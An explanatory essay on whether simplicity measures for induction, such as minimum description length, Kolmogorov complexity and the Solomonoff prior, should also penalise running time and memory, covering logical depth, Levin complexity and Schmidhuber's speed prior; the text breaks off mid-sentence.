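# Occam's Razor and Minimum Description Length: Should Running Time and Scratch Memory Count as Well as Size?

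## Description length, running time and scratch memory: the basic ideas

Occam's razor is the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) discuss it alongside an older maxim of Epicurus, that one should keep every theory consistent with the observations. Neither maxim includes a way to measure simplicity. Minimum description length (MDL), a principle from statistics and information theory, provides one. Under MDL, one writes down the model and the data in bits, using a code fixed in advance, and prefers the model that gives the shortest total description.

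Description length does not include the time or memory needed to run a model. Suppose two models have predicted everything observed so far equally well, but one takes a few lines to state and two weeks to run, while the other takes twice as many lines and runs in a fraction of a second. Under MDL the first is simpler, but people who think about induction disagree on whether that is right. Some count only length, some add a penalty for running time, and some add one for the memory a model uses while it runs. A fourth group sets a limit on computation first and compares lengths only among the models that stay within it. A fifth considers computation when deciding which model to use, but not when deciding which to believe. The choice between these approaches matters when the two models predict different next observations, because preferring one model then means preferring its forecast.

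### Codes and probabilities

A code assigns a string of bits to each thing we might want to describe. Suppose the symbols a, b and c have the codewords 0, 10 and 01. The message 010 could then mean "ab" or "ca". Changing the codeword for c to 11 removes the ambiguity, because no codeword is then the beginning of another. A code with this property is called prefix-free, and someone reading from left to right can tell where each codeword ends without commas. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that MDL can use only prefix-free codes without making messages longer, because any code whose messages always decode uniquely has a prefix-free counterpart with the same codeword lengths.

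Short codewords are scarce. Toss a fair coin again and again and write the results as 0s and 1s. The chance that the tosses begin with one particular codeword of length $L$ is $2^{-L}$. In a prefix-free code no run of tosses can begin with two different codewords, so these chances cannot add up to more than one:

$$\sum_x 2^{-L(x)} \le 1.$$

This is the Kraft inequality. For the codewords 0, 10 and 11, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, the maximum allowed, so shortening the codeword for c would require lengthening another. Conversely, for any set of lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is a prefix-free code with those lengths.

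The terms of the sum behave like probabilities, and this ties coding to statistics. Any code yields a probability distribution, $P(x) = 2^{-L(x)}$, whose total may fall short of one. Any distribution yields a code with lengths

$$L(x) = -\log_2 P(x),$$

rounded up to a whole bit. An outcome with probability 1/8 gets 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 gets 10. One of Grünwald's examples is a string of 10,000 bits with about four times as many 0s as 1s. Treat it as the record of a coin that lands on 1 one time in five. Each 1 then costs about 2.32 bits and each 0 about 0.32, and the whole string takes roughly 7,220 bits instead of 10,000.

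We can't expect such a saving for a string of fair coin tosses, because there are too few short codewords. For any code, the chance of compressing the tosses by more than $k$ bits is below $2^{-k}$, which for 20 bits is less than one in a million. This bound requires the code to be chosen before the data are seen, since afterwards anyone can invent a code that gives the observed string the codeword "1".

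### The two parts of a description

The basic form of MDL adds two lengths. For data $D$ and a model $H$ it selects the model that minimises

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H), \qquad \text{where } L(D \mid H) = -\log_2 P(D \mid H).$$

The first term is the model size, the number of bits needed to describe the model. The second is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the model. Machine-learning researchers call this the log loss, and it is smaller when the model predicts the data better.

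A made-up example illustrates the two terms. A sensor records once a second whether a lamp is on (1) or off (0), for 1,024 seconds. The lamp alternates, but four readings break the pattern. Suppose that in the agreed code "treat each reading as a fair coin toss" takes 10 bits, "the readings alternate" takes 30, and "the readings alternate, except at the places listed" takes 40. The list of exceptions starts with how many there are. Grünwald's simplest code for a positive integer $k$ uses $2\log_2 k + 1$ bits, which is 5 bits for four exceptions. Each exception's place is one of 1,024, so listing it takes another 10 bits.

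| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 10 | 1,024 | 1,034 |
| Strict alternation | 30 | infinite | infinite |
| Alternation with exceptions | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Full list of readings | 1,034 | 0 | 1,034 |

The bare rule fails because it gives the actual record a probability of zero, so no finite codeword can encode it. The full list fits perfectly but saves nothing. The rule with exceptions gives a much shorter description, and would keep its advantage up to 97 exceptions, at which point this rather inefficient way of listing them uses up the saving.

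MDL has always minimised the combined length of the model and the data encoded with it. Minimising model size alone would select the fair coin, which is the smallest model in the table but a useless one. To find the best way to sort a collection of things into classes, Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, proposed choosing the classification that gives "the briefest recording of all the attribute information". Their message first describes each class, then gives each thing's class and its measurements in the code for that class. Minimising the second part alone would produce too many classes, because the fit keeps improving as classes are added. Only minimising the total gives a sensible number of classes. It also lets the preferred model grow as data accumulate, because the second part comes to make up most of the total, and a longer model that predicts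 slightly better can then save more bits than its extra length adds.

Later versions of MDL do not state the model explicitly. They encode the data in one part, with a code designed for a whole family of models, and penalize the family according to how many distinguishable patterns it can fit. This penalty can differ between families with the same number of parameters. Grünwald reports an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt on two laws that relate, for example, the intensity of a light to its perceived brightness. Fechner's law is logarithmic and Stevens's is a power law, and each has two free parameters. The experimenters generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law, and Stevens's law fitted better in 67 per cent of them, purely because it is more flexible. The refined penalty accounts for this difference in flexibility but, like the older penalty, has no term for computation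 steps or memory.

Researchers disagree about what a short description is evidence of. Wallace and Boulton observe that the length of the class descriptions acts as the negative logarithm of a prior probability, so on their account a shorter hypothesis is more probable from the start. Grünwald rejects that reading for MDL. He argues that preferring simple models is a strategy for small samples, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false, and that it can work well even when the process behind the data is very complex. Whether running time should count therefore depends, on the first view, on whether worlds that take longer to compute are less likely, and on Grünwald's view, on whether penalizing running time improves inferences.

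### Kolmogorov complexity

In the lamp example the agreed code was a matter of taste. The most general choice is a programming language, with a program that prints the data serving as the description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and halts:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

Here $U$ is a universal computer, one able to simulate any other, $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits, and the programs form a prefix-free set. The choice of language changes $K$ by at most a constant. A string of a million 1s has very low complexity. The first million binary digits of π look patternless, but a short program can generate them, so their complexity is also very low. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves.

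*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives a short proof that no program can compute $K$ for every string. If one could, another program could take a number $m$, search the strings in order, and print the first with complexity at least $m$. This second program has some fixed length $c$, and specifying $m$ takes at most about $2\log_2 m$ bits, so the printed string would have a description of at most about $c + 2\log_2 m$ bits. For large $m$ this is less than $m$, which contradicts the string's complexity being at least $m$.

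Practical MDL gets around the obstacle by using narrower codes, such as one for polynomials, for which we can calculate the shortest description. Computing power limits our ability to find descriptions, but practical MDL still doesn't penalize a model for running slowly. Ideal MDL restricts computation even less. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that the definition of $K$ assumes a computer with unlimited memory, and it places no limit on how long the shortest program runs before it halts.

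Ray Solomonoff, who wanted a general theory of inductive reasoning, set out the basic ideas in a report of November 1960. According to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Andrei Kolmogorov began lecturing on description complexity in Moscow at about the same time. Solomonoff's theory, published in 1964, gives every program a prior weight that halves with each extra bit of length. Kolmogorov published his account in 1965, and Gregory Chaitin independently published his a year later. Wallace, working with Boulton in Sydney, arrived at the two-part message without knowing of this work. Jorma Rissanen, whose name is most closely associated with MDL, drew on Kolmogorov's paper. In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978), he applied the principle to time series, choosing both a model's structure and its parameter values to minimize the number of digits needed to write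 down the observations.

### Four costs

Arguments about whether computation should count easily go wrong because they involve at least four quantities measured in only two units, bits and steps. Model size is the number of bits needed to state the model. Scratch memory is the number of bits of storage the model uses while it runs. Running time is the number of steps the model takes to produce its predictions, and search time is the number of steps needed to find or train the model.

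Grünwald and Vitányi define Kolmogorov complexity on a machine with three tapes: an input tape that holds the program, a work tape that serves as scratch memory, and an output tape. The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, however much of the work tape that program uses. A program that computes the digits of π stays the same size however many digits it prints, but the numbers it works with grow with every digit. A program that stores the digits as a list is far longer but needs almost no scratch memory.

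Running time and search time can differ even more. By the standard estimates used in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), training a neural network with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens (small chunks of text or other data) takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, and evaluating it takes about $2N$ per token. For a network with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, training takes $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations and running it over a thousand tokens takes $2 \times 10^{12}$, a ratio of sixty million to one. The gap can be larger still for short programs because, as Finzi and colleagues note, searching directly through the space of programs is intractable. A rule that runs in a moment may therefore be one that nobody could have found by search. Wallace and Boulton left search out of the score from the start because they wanted a measure of a classification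 "completely independent of the process used to generate" it.

Description length, running time and memory can each be restricted separately. Finzi and colleagues minimise the usual two-part length, but only over programs that finish within a stated number of steps. They add that one could instead limit memory, or admit only the models that a given training procedure can reach. It is also possible to penalise a quantity without capping it. Levin complexity, for instance, adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. A program that writes one cell per step cannot fill more cells than it takes steps, so heavy use of memory implies a long run. A long run can still use little memory, because the program can keep reusing the same few cells.

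### Three programs for the same data

An invented example illustrates the disagreement with numbers. Three programs each print the same string of $2^{20}$ bits, a little over a million. The first is a table that contains the string and copies it out. The second is a short rule that takes an extremely long time to run, and the third is a somewhat longer rule that runs quickly but needs scratch memory.

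| Program | Model size (bits) | Running time (steps) | Scratch memory (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | about 1,048,576 | $2^{20}$ (about a million) | 20 |
| Slow rule | 400 | $2^{50}$ (about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$) | $2^{12}$ (4,096) |
| Quick rule | 900 | $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) | $2^{18}$ (262,144) |

All three programs reproduce the data exactly, so the second term of the MDL formula is zero for each, and the description length is the size of the program. Suppose also that the programs are already given, so the comparison excludes the time needed to find them. The table's 20 bits of scratch memory are just enough for a counter that keeps its place in the string.

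On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the table finishes in a thousandth of a second, the quick rule in about three hundredths, and the slow rule in thirteen days. The slow rule is the shortest, by 500 bits over the quick rule and by more than a million over the table. The table is the fastest and uses the least scratch memory. The quick rule is not the best on any of these measures, and it uses 64 times as much scratch memory as the slow rule, but someone who has little disk space and can't wait thirteen days would still choose it. To rank the programs overall, we have to decide how much weight to give each step and each cell of memory relative to a bit of program, and ordinary MDL gives steps and memory no weight.

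## The case for counting length alone

Many people who study induction think steps and memory should carry no weight. In their view, the time it takes to compute a hypothesis has no bearing on whether it is true. They rely mainly on Solomonoff's prediction method and the limit he later proved on its errors.

### The Solomonoff prior and its error bound

Suppose we feed random bits to a universal computer, tossing a coin for each one. Most of the resulting programs do nothing useful, but some print a string that begins with the observations $x$. The Solomonoff prior gives $x$ the probability that this happens:

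$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-|p|}.$$

The asterisk means that more output may follow $x$. To avoid counting a program twice, the sum includes only programs that would no longer print $x$ if we removed their last bit. Each program $p$ has the weight $2^{-|p|}$, which is the chance of getting exactly its bits by tossing a fair coin. To forecast the next bit, we compare $M(x1)$ with $M(x0)$.

The preference for short programs follows from treating all bit strings alike. Rathmanner and Hutter start by giving every string of $\ell$ bits the same weight, $2^{-\ell}$. If a program $p$ reads only the first $|p|$ bits of a string, the remaining bits don't affect what it does. The $2^{\ell-|p|}$ strings that begin with $p$ therefore all behave as the same program, and their combined weight is $2^{-|p|}$. Each extra bit in the program halves the number of these strings and therefore the weight.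 Running time doesn't affect the weight, because the number of strings depends only on the program's length.

In the earlier example, the slow rule took 400 bits and the quick rule 900, so the slow rule starts with $2^{500}$ times the quick rule's weight. If both fit all the data so far but disagree about the next bit, the forecast will follow the slow rule almost entirely, unless some other short program also fits.

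The error bound rests on one inequality. Let $\mu$ be any computable probability distribution over sequences, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest program that computes it. Coin tosses produce that program with probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The tosses that follow can then serve as the source of randomness for drawing a sequence from $\mu$, which begins with $x$ with probability $\mu(x)$. So, up to a constant factor that depends on the programming language,

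$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x).$$

Because $M$ dominates $\mu$, taking logarithms shows that the log loss of $M$ exceeds that of $\mu$ by at most $K(\mu)$ bits plus a constant on every sequence, however long.

If $\mu$ really does generate the data, this excess also limits the errors in the forecasts. We can split it into one term for each step. The expected size of each term, in natural logarithms, is at least twice the squared difference between the probability that $M$ gives to the next bit being 1 and the true probability, once the forecasts for 0 and 1 have been scaled to add up to one. Summing over all steps gives

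$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(M(1\mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1\mid x_{<t}))^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu),$$

again up to a constant. Rathmanner and Hutter state the bound as $K(\mu)\ln 2$ because they add the squared errors for both possible next symbols, and Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, uses the halved form.

For a process with a 400-bit program, the expected total squared error is at most about 139. Each forecast that misses the true probability by a tenth or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such forecasts is below 14,000 in an infinite sequence. The bound is sharper for a deterministic process, where the total log loss of $M$ is at most $K(\mu)$ bits, as Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) show in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*. $M$ loses at least one bit each time it gives the true next bit a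 probability of one half or less, so for the slow rule this can happen at most about 400 times. With a random process, even a forecaster who knew $\mu$ would keep making errors, and *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that the number of extra errors $M$ makes is on the order of the square root of that forecaster's total.

Running time appears in neither the proof nor the bound. The proof uses a single fact about $\mu$, its weight in the sum, which depends only on length. The bound counts wrong forecasts but not the time taken to produce them, as if every program in the sum could run for as long as it needed.

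If we lowered the weight of slow programs, the bound for a process whose weight fell by $b$ bits would rise by about $0.35b$. The guarantee would be worse in a world that takes a long time to compute, but giving the weight taken from slow programs to fast ones would improve it in a world that is quick to compute. The theorem therefore shows that prediction can succeed without a time penalty, but showing that there should be no penalty also requires a reason to give slow programs their full weight.

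### Why bits cost probability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, gives a reason for counting length in *Decoherence is Simple*. He starts with the rule that "X and Y" can't be more probable than X alone. If a story contains ten details, each of which could be true or false, there are 1,024 equally detailed stories. At most one of them is true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than one, and their average probability is less than a thousandth.

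Each bit of a program is either 0 or 1, and the two values are mutually exclusive, so every added bit divides the available probability again. A prior based on program length leaves out memory and running time, Yudkowsky writes, because they "aren't mutually exclusive possibilities". Once the program is fixed, even its billionth step follows from the earlier ones, so running it that long doesn't divide its probability among rival hypotheses.

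One of Yudkowsky's examples is a lottery with a million tickets. "Someone will win" is simpler than "I will win", because its probability is the sum of every ticket's chance and it doesn't have to name a ticket. A friend who has bought one wrongly argues the reverse, on the grounds that "I will win" mentions one person instead of a million. On this account, a theory's length includes whatever the theory has to specify, but not the consequences that follow from it. Yudkowsky applies this to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, whose worlds all follow from the same compact laws.

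This explains why a program's length should reduce its probability, but it doesn't rule out a penalty for running time. Each program could instead have the weight $2^{-|p|}f(t(p))$, where $f$ is any function that falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of steps $t(p)$ grows. No weight is larger than before, so the total still doesn't exceed one, and the new weights are consistent with the rules of probability.

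A deterministic program takes exactly one number of steps to print the data, so different running times are mutually exclusive, and any prior must give very long ones a small total probability. The Solomonoff prior already does this without penalizing any individual program, although the probability falls extremely slowly as running time grows. Among the halting programs of at most $n$ bits, the one that runs longest has a weight of at least $2^{-n}$, but its running time, called the busy beaver number for $n$, grows faster than any computable function of $n$.

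Probability theory also does not fix the exact weight of each program. The weights of $n$-bit programs must be small on average when $n$ is large, which generally favours short programs, but a prior can still give a particular long program more weight than a particular short one.

Yudkowsky establishes that probability theory does not require a time penalty. Anyone who wants one needs a further reason, such as evidence that the world takes little computation to simulate. He thinks the evidence suggests the opposite, because astronomers have repeatedly discovered that the universe is larger than people had supposed.

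### Slow computation as the mark of a long history

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, draws a different conclusion from long running times. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he asks what increases when matter organizes itself into something like a living thing. He proposes "logical depth", roughly the number of computational steps in an object's most plausible history. Randomness is the wrong measure, because a string of coin tosses has maximal Kolmogorov complexity but no organization.

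*Measuring complexity* (2019) illustrates the idea with two programs that output the structure of a piece of matter. One prints the positions of the electrons and nuclei from a list, and is very long but very fast. The other derives the structure from quantum mechanics, and is much shorter but much slower. If the shorter description is the better explanation, the slow calculation is a better guide than the list to how the structure arose.

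The obvious definition of depth, the running time of the shortest program, is unstable because a program only one bit longer may be enormously faster. A trivial change in the programming language can therefore change the answer. In *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013) construct an infinite sequence of strings whose depth rises faster than any computable function, but becomes computable when they allow one more bit of slack in program length.

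Bennett therefore uses two numbers. His essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012) defines an object as $d$-deep with $s$ bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than $d$ steps can be compressed by at least $s$ bits.

Suppose that no program shorter than the quick rule prints the string in fewer than $2^{50}$ steps. Then we can describe the quick rule indirectly by running the slow rule and searching for the first program that prints the same string in fewer than $2^{50}$ steps. That description needs little more than the slow rule's 400 bits, so nearly 500 of the quick rule's 900 bits are redundant. If other fast programs are at least as redundant, the string is $2^{50}$-deep with almost 500 bits of significance. Bennett regards the redundant bits as ad hoc assumptions. Believing that the string had a quick origin would be like believing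 that a fair coin had landed tails almost 500 times in a row.

A string of zeros is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because no program for it is much shorter than one that copies it from a list. The second million digits of π may be deep, because the known short programs for them do a lot of calculation, but nobody has proved that they are. In Bennett's view, a fossil is deep because it is plausible only as the product of a long evolution, whereas a hammer blow can produce the matching surfaces of broken glass. Even an old rock may be shallow if a computer could quickly simulate its uneventful history.

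Depth also grows slowly. Bennett proved that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability. A flask of sterile nutrient will not quickly produce bacteria by itself, but one added bacterium can soon fill it with copies. On this account, the organization arrived with the first bacterium, and copying added very little.

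If Bennett is right, a time penalty can count against the explanations we want. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery* (2023) reports his thesis that the most probable explanation of the organized information in DNA is an extremely long process of evolution. A severe enough penalty on computation would make it more probable that DNA arose recently and that all the signs of its history were coincidences. How much this matters depends on the size of the penalty. Levin complexity, which adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time, would bring the slow rule to 450 bits and the quick rule to 925, so the slow rule would still win easily. Depth is therefore a much stronger argument against harsh penalties than against logarithmic ones.

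Bennett assumes that an object's shortest program is its most plausible explanation. Someone who prefers quick programs would reject that assumption, so his argument is not independent evidence for counting length alone. It does offer a consistent account in which counting length alone leads to sensible conclusions about fossils, crystals and coin tosses.

Counting length alone doesn't always favour a long history, either. Bennett considers a simple grid of cells that has followed a fixed rule for so long that its state has lost nearly all trace of its past. The best explanation of that state is a quick program that lists it almost verbatim. A program that replayed the true history would have to specify how many steps to run, and a huge number with no pattern takes many bits to write down, so the long running time counts against this hypothesis by making the program longer.

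### No free lunch and accessible information

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a new version of the case for length in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They start from the "no free lunch" theorems rather than from the assumption that the world is simple. According to these theorems, no learning method does better than chance on average over all possible worlds.

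They illustrate the problem with an unknown function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another. Suppose it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. What does it return for 0? There are $19^{16}$ functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and each of the 19 possible answers has exactly the same number of them behind it. Most people would guess that the function returns its input, so that the answer is 0. But the rule

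$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

fits the three observations just as well, and gives 9.

Standard learning theory gives a reason to choose from a small set of hypotheses, since a large set can fit almost anything, but it doesn't determine which small set to use. For example, there are 361 straight-line rules $a_1x + a_0$, including the natural guess, and there are also 361 rules of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$, including the strange cubic rule.

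Ebtekar and colleagues argue that learning from experience which kinds of rule tend to work is itself an inference from past cases to new ones, so the same counting applies to it. They imagine a population of creatures, each born with one of the possible functions. Each day, only those that answer correctly survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, every survivor fits the data, but if the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 passes the next test. Evolution can't produce a bias from a uniform start, though it can strengthen an existing one.

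So some bias has to come first. Ebtekar and colleagues propose a bias towards accessibility, an idea they take from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. A prediction method is accessible if a short program can produce it from the information we already have. In their example, someone with no background information needs the whole text of *Hamlet*, someone with the right decompression software needs only a compressed file, and someone with an internet connection needs only an address. In the example with 19 numbers, it is easy to write a program that settles on "return the input" after the first observation. To pick out the cubic rule that early, we would have to build the other two observations into the program.

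Formally, they let the universal computer consult a store of background information $q$, and write $M^q$ for the Solomonoff prior on that computer. This is also their answer to the worry that length depends on the programming language, since $q$ can include every language we know. Their main theorem compares $M^q$ with any rival predictor, whose program is $p$, on any data $x$ whatever:

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \;\le\; I^q(p : x) + c.$$

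Here $L$ is the log loss in bits, $\mu_p$ denotes the rival's forecasts, and $c$ is a constant that depends only on the universal computer. The term $I^q(p:x)$ is the information that the rival's program $p$ adds about the data beyond $q$, measured as the number of bits by which the loss of $M^q$ would fall if the computer could also read $p$. The proof is that a computer with access to $p$ can simulate the rival and do as well, up to a constant.

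A rival can beat $M^q$ by a wide margin only if it contains information about the data that isn't in $q$, or if it is very lucky. A rival that stores a thousand bits of tomorrow's data can win by about a thousand bits, but adding a million irrelevant random bits would only make its program longer. Another theorem shows that a short program, even one using coin tosses, can't be expected to generate much information about the data.

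The new theorem improves on the older bound in one respect. The older bound is weak if the world is complicated, because $K(\mu)$ is then large. The new theorem assumes nothing about the world and restricts only the rivals, so it still applies when every accessible method predicts badly.

In the appendix, Ebtekar and colleagues consider a rival that might improve its forecasts the longer it runs, and ask what happens if we stop it after $t$ steps. The bound then grows by the number of bits needed to state the time limit. This number is tiny for any run that could take place, because we can always round the limit up to one that is easy to describe. With $k$ bits we can specify a limit as large as the busy beaver number for $k$. A Turing machine with only five states can run for 47,176,870 steps before it halts, and one with six can run for longer than ordinary notation can express. A rival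 would need a running time of that kind to gain many bits on $M^q$ merely by computing for longer.

The same appendix describes a way to approximate $M^q$ by running all programs in parallel, giving each $n$-bit prefix a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the time. The result competes with every short and fast predictor, but it runs longer by a factor exponential in the predictor's length. For a 400-bit predictor, that factor is about $2^{400}$, which no physical computer could manage. The theorem establishes how little data an ideal predictor needs. It does not rank predictors that must share a limited amount of computation, and Ebtekar and colleagues place the trade-off between time and data beyond their scope.

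### A standard that nobody can compute

The usual objection to counting length alone is that no one can use the Solomonoff prior. Computing it exactly would require knowing which programs eventually print the data, and no program can decide that in general.

Defenders of the Solomonoff prior reply that any predictor this good has to be uncomputable. The prior makes only finitely many errors on every computable sequence, and no method that we could run can guarantee that. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the argument in 1963, and Ebtekar and colleagues repeat it. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one to which the predictor gives the higher probability. The predictor is then wrong about every bit, even though the sequence takes only about as long to compute as the predictor's forecasts.

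The same trick works against $M^q$ itself, using a sequence that no program can compute. If we score only right and wrong guesses, $M^q$ gets every bit of that sequence wrong, while either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem holds for log loss but not for this simpler score. They also doubt that such a sequence would ever arise naturally.

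Rathmanner and Hutter defend the prior as a "gold standard", a phrase they take from Solomonoff. They compare it with perfect play in chess, which in principle could be found by searching every continuation to the end of the game. No computer can do that, but chess programs search a few moves ahead and estimate the rest, and in 1997 one of them beat the world champion. Chemists similarly use approximations to quantum electrodynamics because they can rarely solve its equations for a real molecule. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* that even if we can't compute $K$ for most strings, its definition turns vague claims, such as that most strings have no pattern, into theorems.

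Rathmanner and Hutter classify MDL as an approximation to this standard, along with ordinary file compressors and Levin complexity. Researchers have used compressors in place of $K$ to reconstruct the evolutionary tree of 24 mammals from their DNA. On this view, a penalty for running time is part of the approximation method. It keeps a search from getting stuck on programs that never finish, but it is not evidence about which hypotheses are true.

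The comparison with chess only partly supports the standard. A player with two minutes on the clock still wants to win, so perfect play remains the right definition of success. But starting the perfect search and stopping when time runs out may not be the best way to use those two minutes. Ebtekar and colleagues are cautious here. They recommend that general-purpose AI systems aim for their bound at least when they have far more computing power than the predictors they compete with, and they leave time-limited versions of accessibility to future work.

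## The case for counting running time

Anyone who has to make a forecast by a deadline must decide how many steps to spend on each program worth trying. Levin complexity, the best-known way of counting running time, grew out of that problem:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p}\{\,|p| + \log_2 t(p,x)\,\}.$$

Here $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print $x$. One more bit of length counts as much as a doubling of running time. This equivalence follows from a simple schedule for running every program.

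### A schedule for running every program

We can't run all programs one after another, because the first one that never halts would keep the rest from running. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes a procedure called FAST that avoids this by working in phases. In phase $i$ it runs every program $p$ of at most $i$ bits for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, where $|p|$ is the program's length in bits. In phase 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps, a 4-bit program gets 64 and a 10-bit program gets one. In phase 11, each of them gets twice as many.

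With these shares, the strings of each length get the same total time. There are twice as many 4-bit strings as 3-bit strings, so each 4-bit string gets half as many steps. In phase 10, each length from 1 to 10 gets a total of 1,024 steps. FAST restarts every program in each phase, but this wastes little time because each phase takes about twice as long as the one before.

A program that needs $t$ steps finishes in phase $i$ if $t \le 2^{i-|p|}$, which is the same as

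$$|p| + \log_2 t \le i.$$

The string $x$ therefore first appears in phase $Kt(x)$, rounded up to a whole number. Adding one bit to the program or doubling its running time delays $x$ by one phase.

The idea behind FAST is older. In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026, first published in 1984), Leonid Levin showed that a single algorithm can list everything with a $Kt$ of $n$ in about $2^n$ steps ($e^n$ in his paper, which uses natural logarithms). Up to a constant, no other measure with this property assigns lower values. Levin also considered search problems, in which a proposed solution is easy to check but may be hard to find. Trying candidates in order of $Kt$, rather than length, solves any such problem as fast as the best possible method, up to a constant factor.

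*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes the same search in terms of probability. Given a total time $T$, the search tests each candidate $q$ only while $t(q) < P(q)\,T$, where $P(q)$ is the candidate's prior probability. If $P(q) = 2^{-|q|}$, taking logarithms gives $|q| + \log_2 t(q) < \log_2 T$, where the left side is Levin's sum.

The constant factor can be enormous. Schmidhuber compares FAST with a cruder schedule that runs the first program on every second step, the second program on every second step of those left over, and so on. The program in place $k$ on the list gets one step in $2^k$. A 400-bit program is at around place $2^{400}$, so it runs about $2^{2^{400}}$ times slower under this schedule. FAST reduces the slowdown to a factor of roughly $2^{400}$, as in the parallel scheme of Ebtekar and colleagues, and this factor stays the same however much the program prints. *A Variation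 of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems (2017)* attributes the method's limited use in practice to this constant.

### The speed prior

FAST is only a schedule, and a prior also needs probabilities. Each phase takes about twice as long as the last, so Schmidhuber gives it half the probability. The result is the speed prior:

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p\,\to_i\,x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

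The inner sum covers the programs that print a string beginning with $x$ in phase $i$. As $i$ grows, this sum approaches the Solomonoff prior $M(x)$. A program that finishes only in a very late phase has its full weight in $M$ but almost none of it in $S$.

We can also draw a string from the speed prior by tossing a coin. We toss until the first head and, if that takes $i$ tosses, allow the computer $2^i$ steps. Whenever the computer needs another bit of program as it runs, we toss again to supply one and halve the number of steps allowed.

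Schmidhuber bases the prior on the postulate that the total probability of everything that takes more than $t$ steps to compute is inversely proportional to $t$. He imagines a "Great Programmer" who wants to compute all possible universes and has large but limited resources. This programmer would choose FAST because it computes every universe as quickly as that universe's fastest program, up to a constant factor. An observer inside one of the universes doesn't know which phase the computation has reached, but can reasonably suppose that the programmer is less likely to run later phases because they require more computation. If the probability of running a phase is inversely proportional to the computation it requires, the postulate follows.

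Under this prior, fast explanations eventually outweigh slow ones. Suppose some program prints the first $n$ bits of a sequence in $f(n)$ steps. Schmidhuber proves that programs whose running time grows faster than $f(n)$ contribute a share of $S$ that approaches zero as $n$ increases. He therefore recommends predicting the continuation that gives the whole sequence the lowest $Kt$. He also derives several predictions about physics, including that radioactive decay follows a hidden pattern.

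### The assumption that something computes the world

One objection is that the postulate assumes a machine is computing the world. Schmidhuber (2003) openly accepts this in *The New AI*, where he assumes that a deterministic machine generates the data and finds it plausible that the machine has limited resources. Solomonoff assumed less, requiring only that the probabilities be computable, so the events themselves can be random.

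The postulate gives people no reason to expect events that are hard to compute to be rare unless they think a machine is running the world. The steps it counts are steps in a simulation. Astronomers may need many such steps to predict how three bodies will move under gravity, but it doesn't follow that the motion itself requires any computation.

Even if such a machine exists, the postulate also requires that its costs resemble those of the computer we use to define $t$, and that the probability fall at the stated rate. In the 2003 version, Schmidhuber says only that the total should be "at most inversely proportional to t". A prior with the weight $2^{-|p|}/t^2$ also meets that condition, so someone who accepts this version of the argument could still choose a steeper penalty.

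One reply is that every prior makes assumptions. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, takes a prior to express inductive assumptions that we can't justify absolutely, and concludes that in this sense no prior is universal. That applies equally to both priors, so it favours neither. Schmidhuber also argues that his speed prior tolerates some error about the machine. If the true program isn't the most efficient one, or runs on a different computer, the speed prior should still predict nearly as well as the prior that fits the actual machine.

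One can also defend the speed prior on the basis of how well it predicts and how much work it takes to compute, without making any claim about where the data come from.

### How well speed priors predict

For more than a decade, nobody had a general bound on the errors of a speed prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved the first one. They worked mainly with a new variant that penalizes $Kt$ more directly:

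$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p\,\to\,x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

The variant also satisfies the postulate. If $x$ takes more than $t$ steps to compute, every term in its sum is smaller than $2^{-|p|}/t$. By the Kraft inequality, the weights $2^{-|p|}$ sum to at most one, so the total probability of all such strings is at most $1/t$.

Filan and colleagues also showed that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's original prior equals

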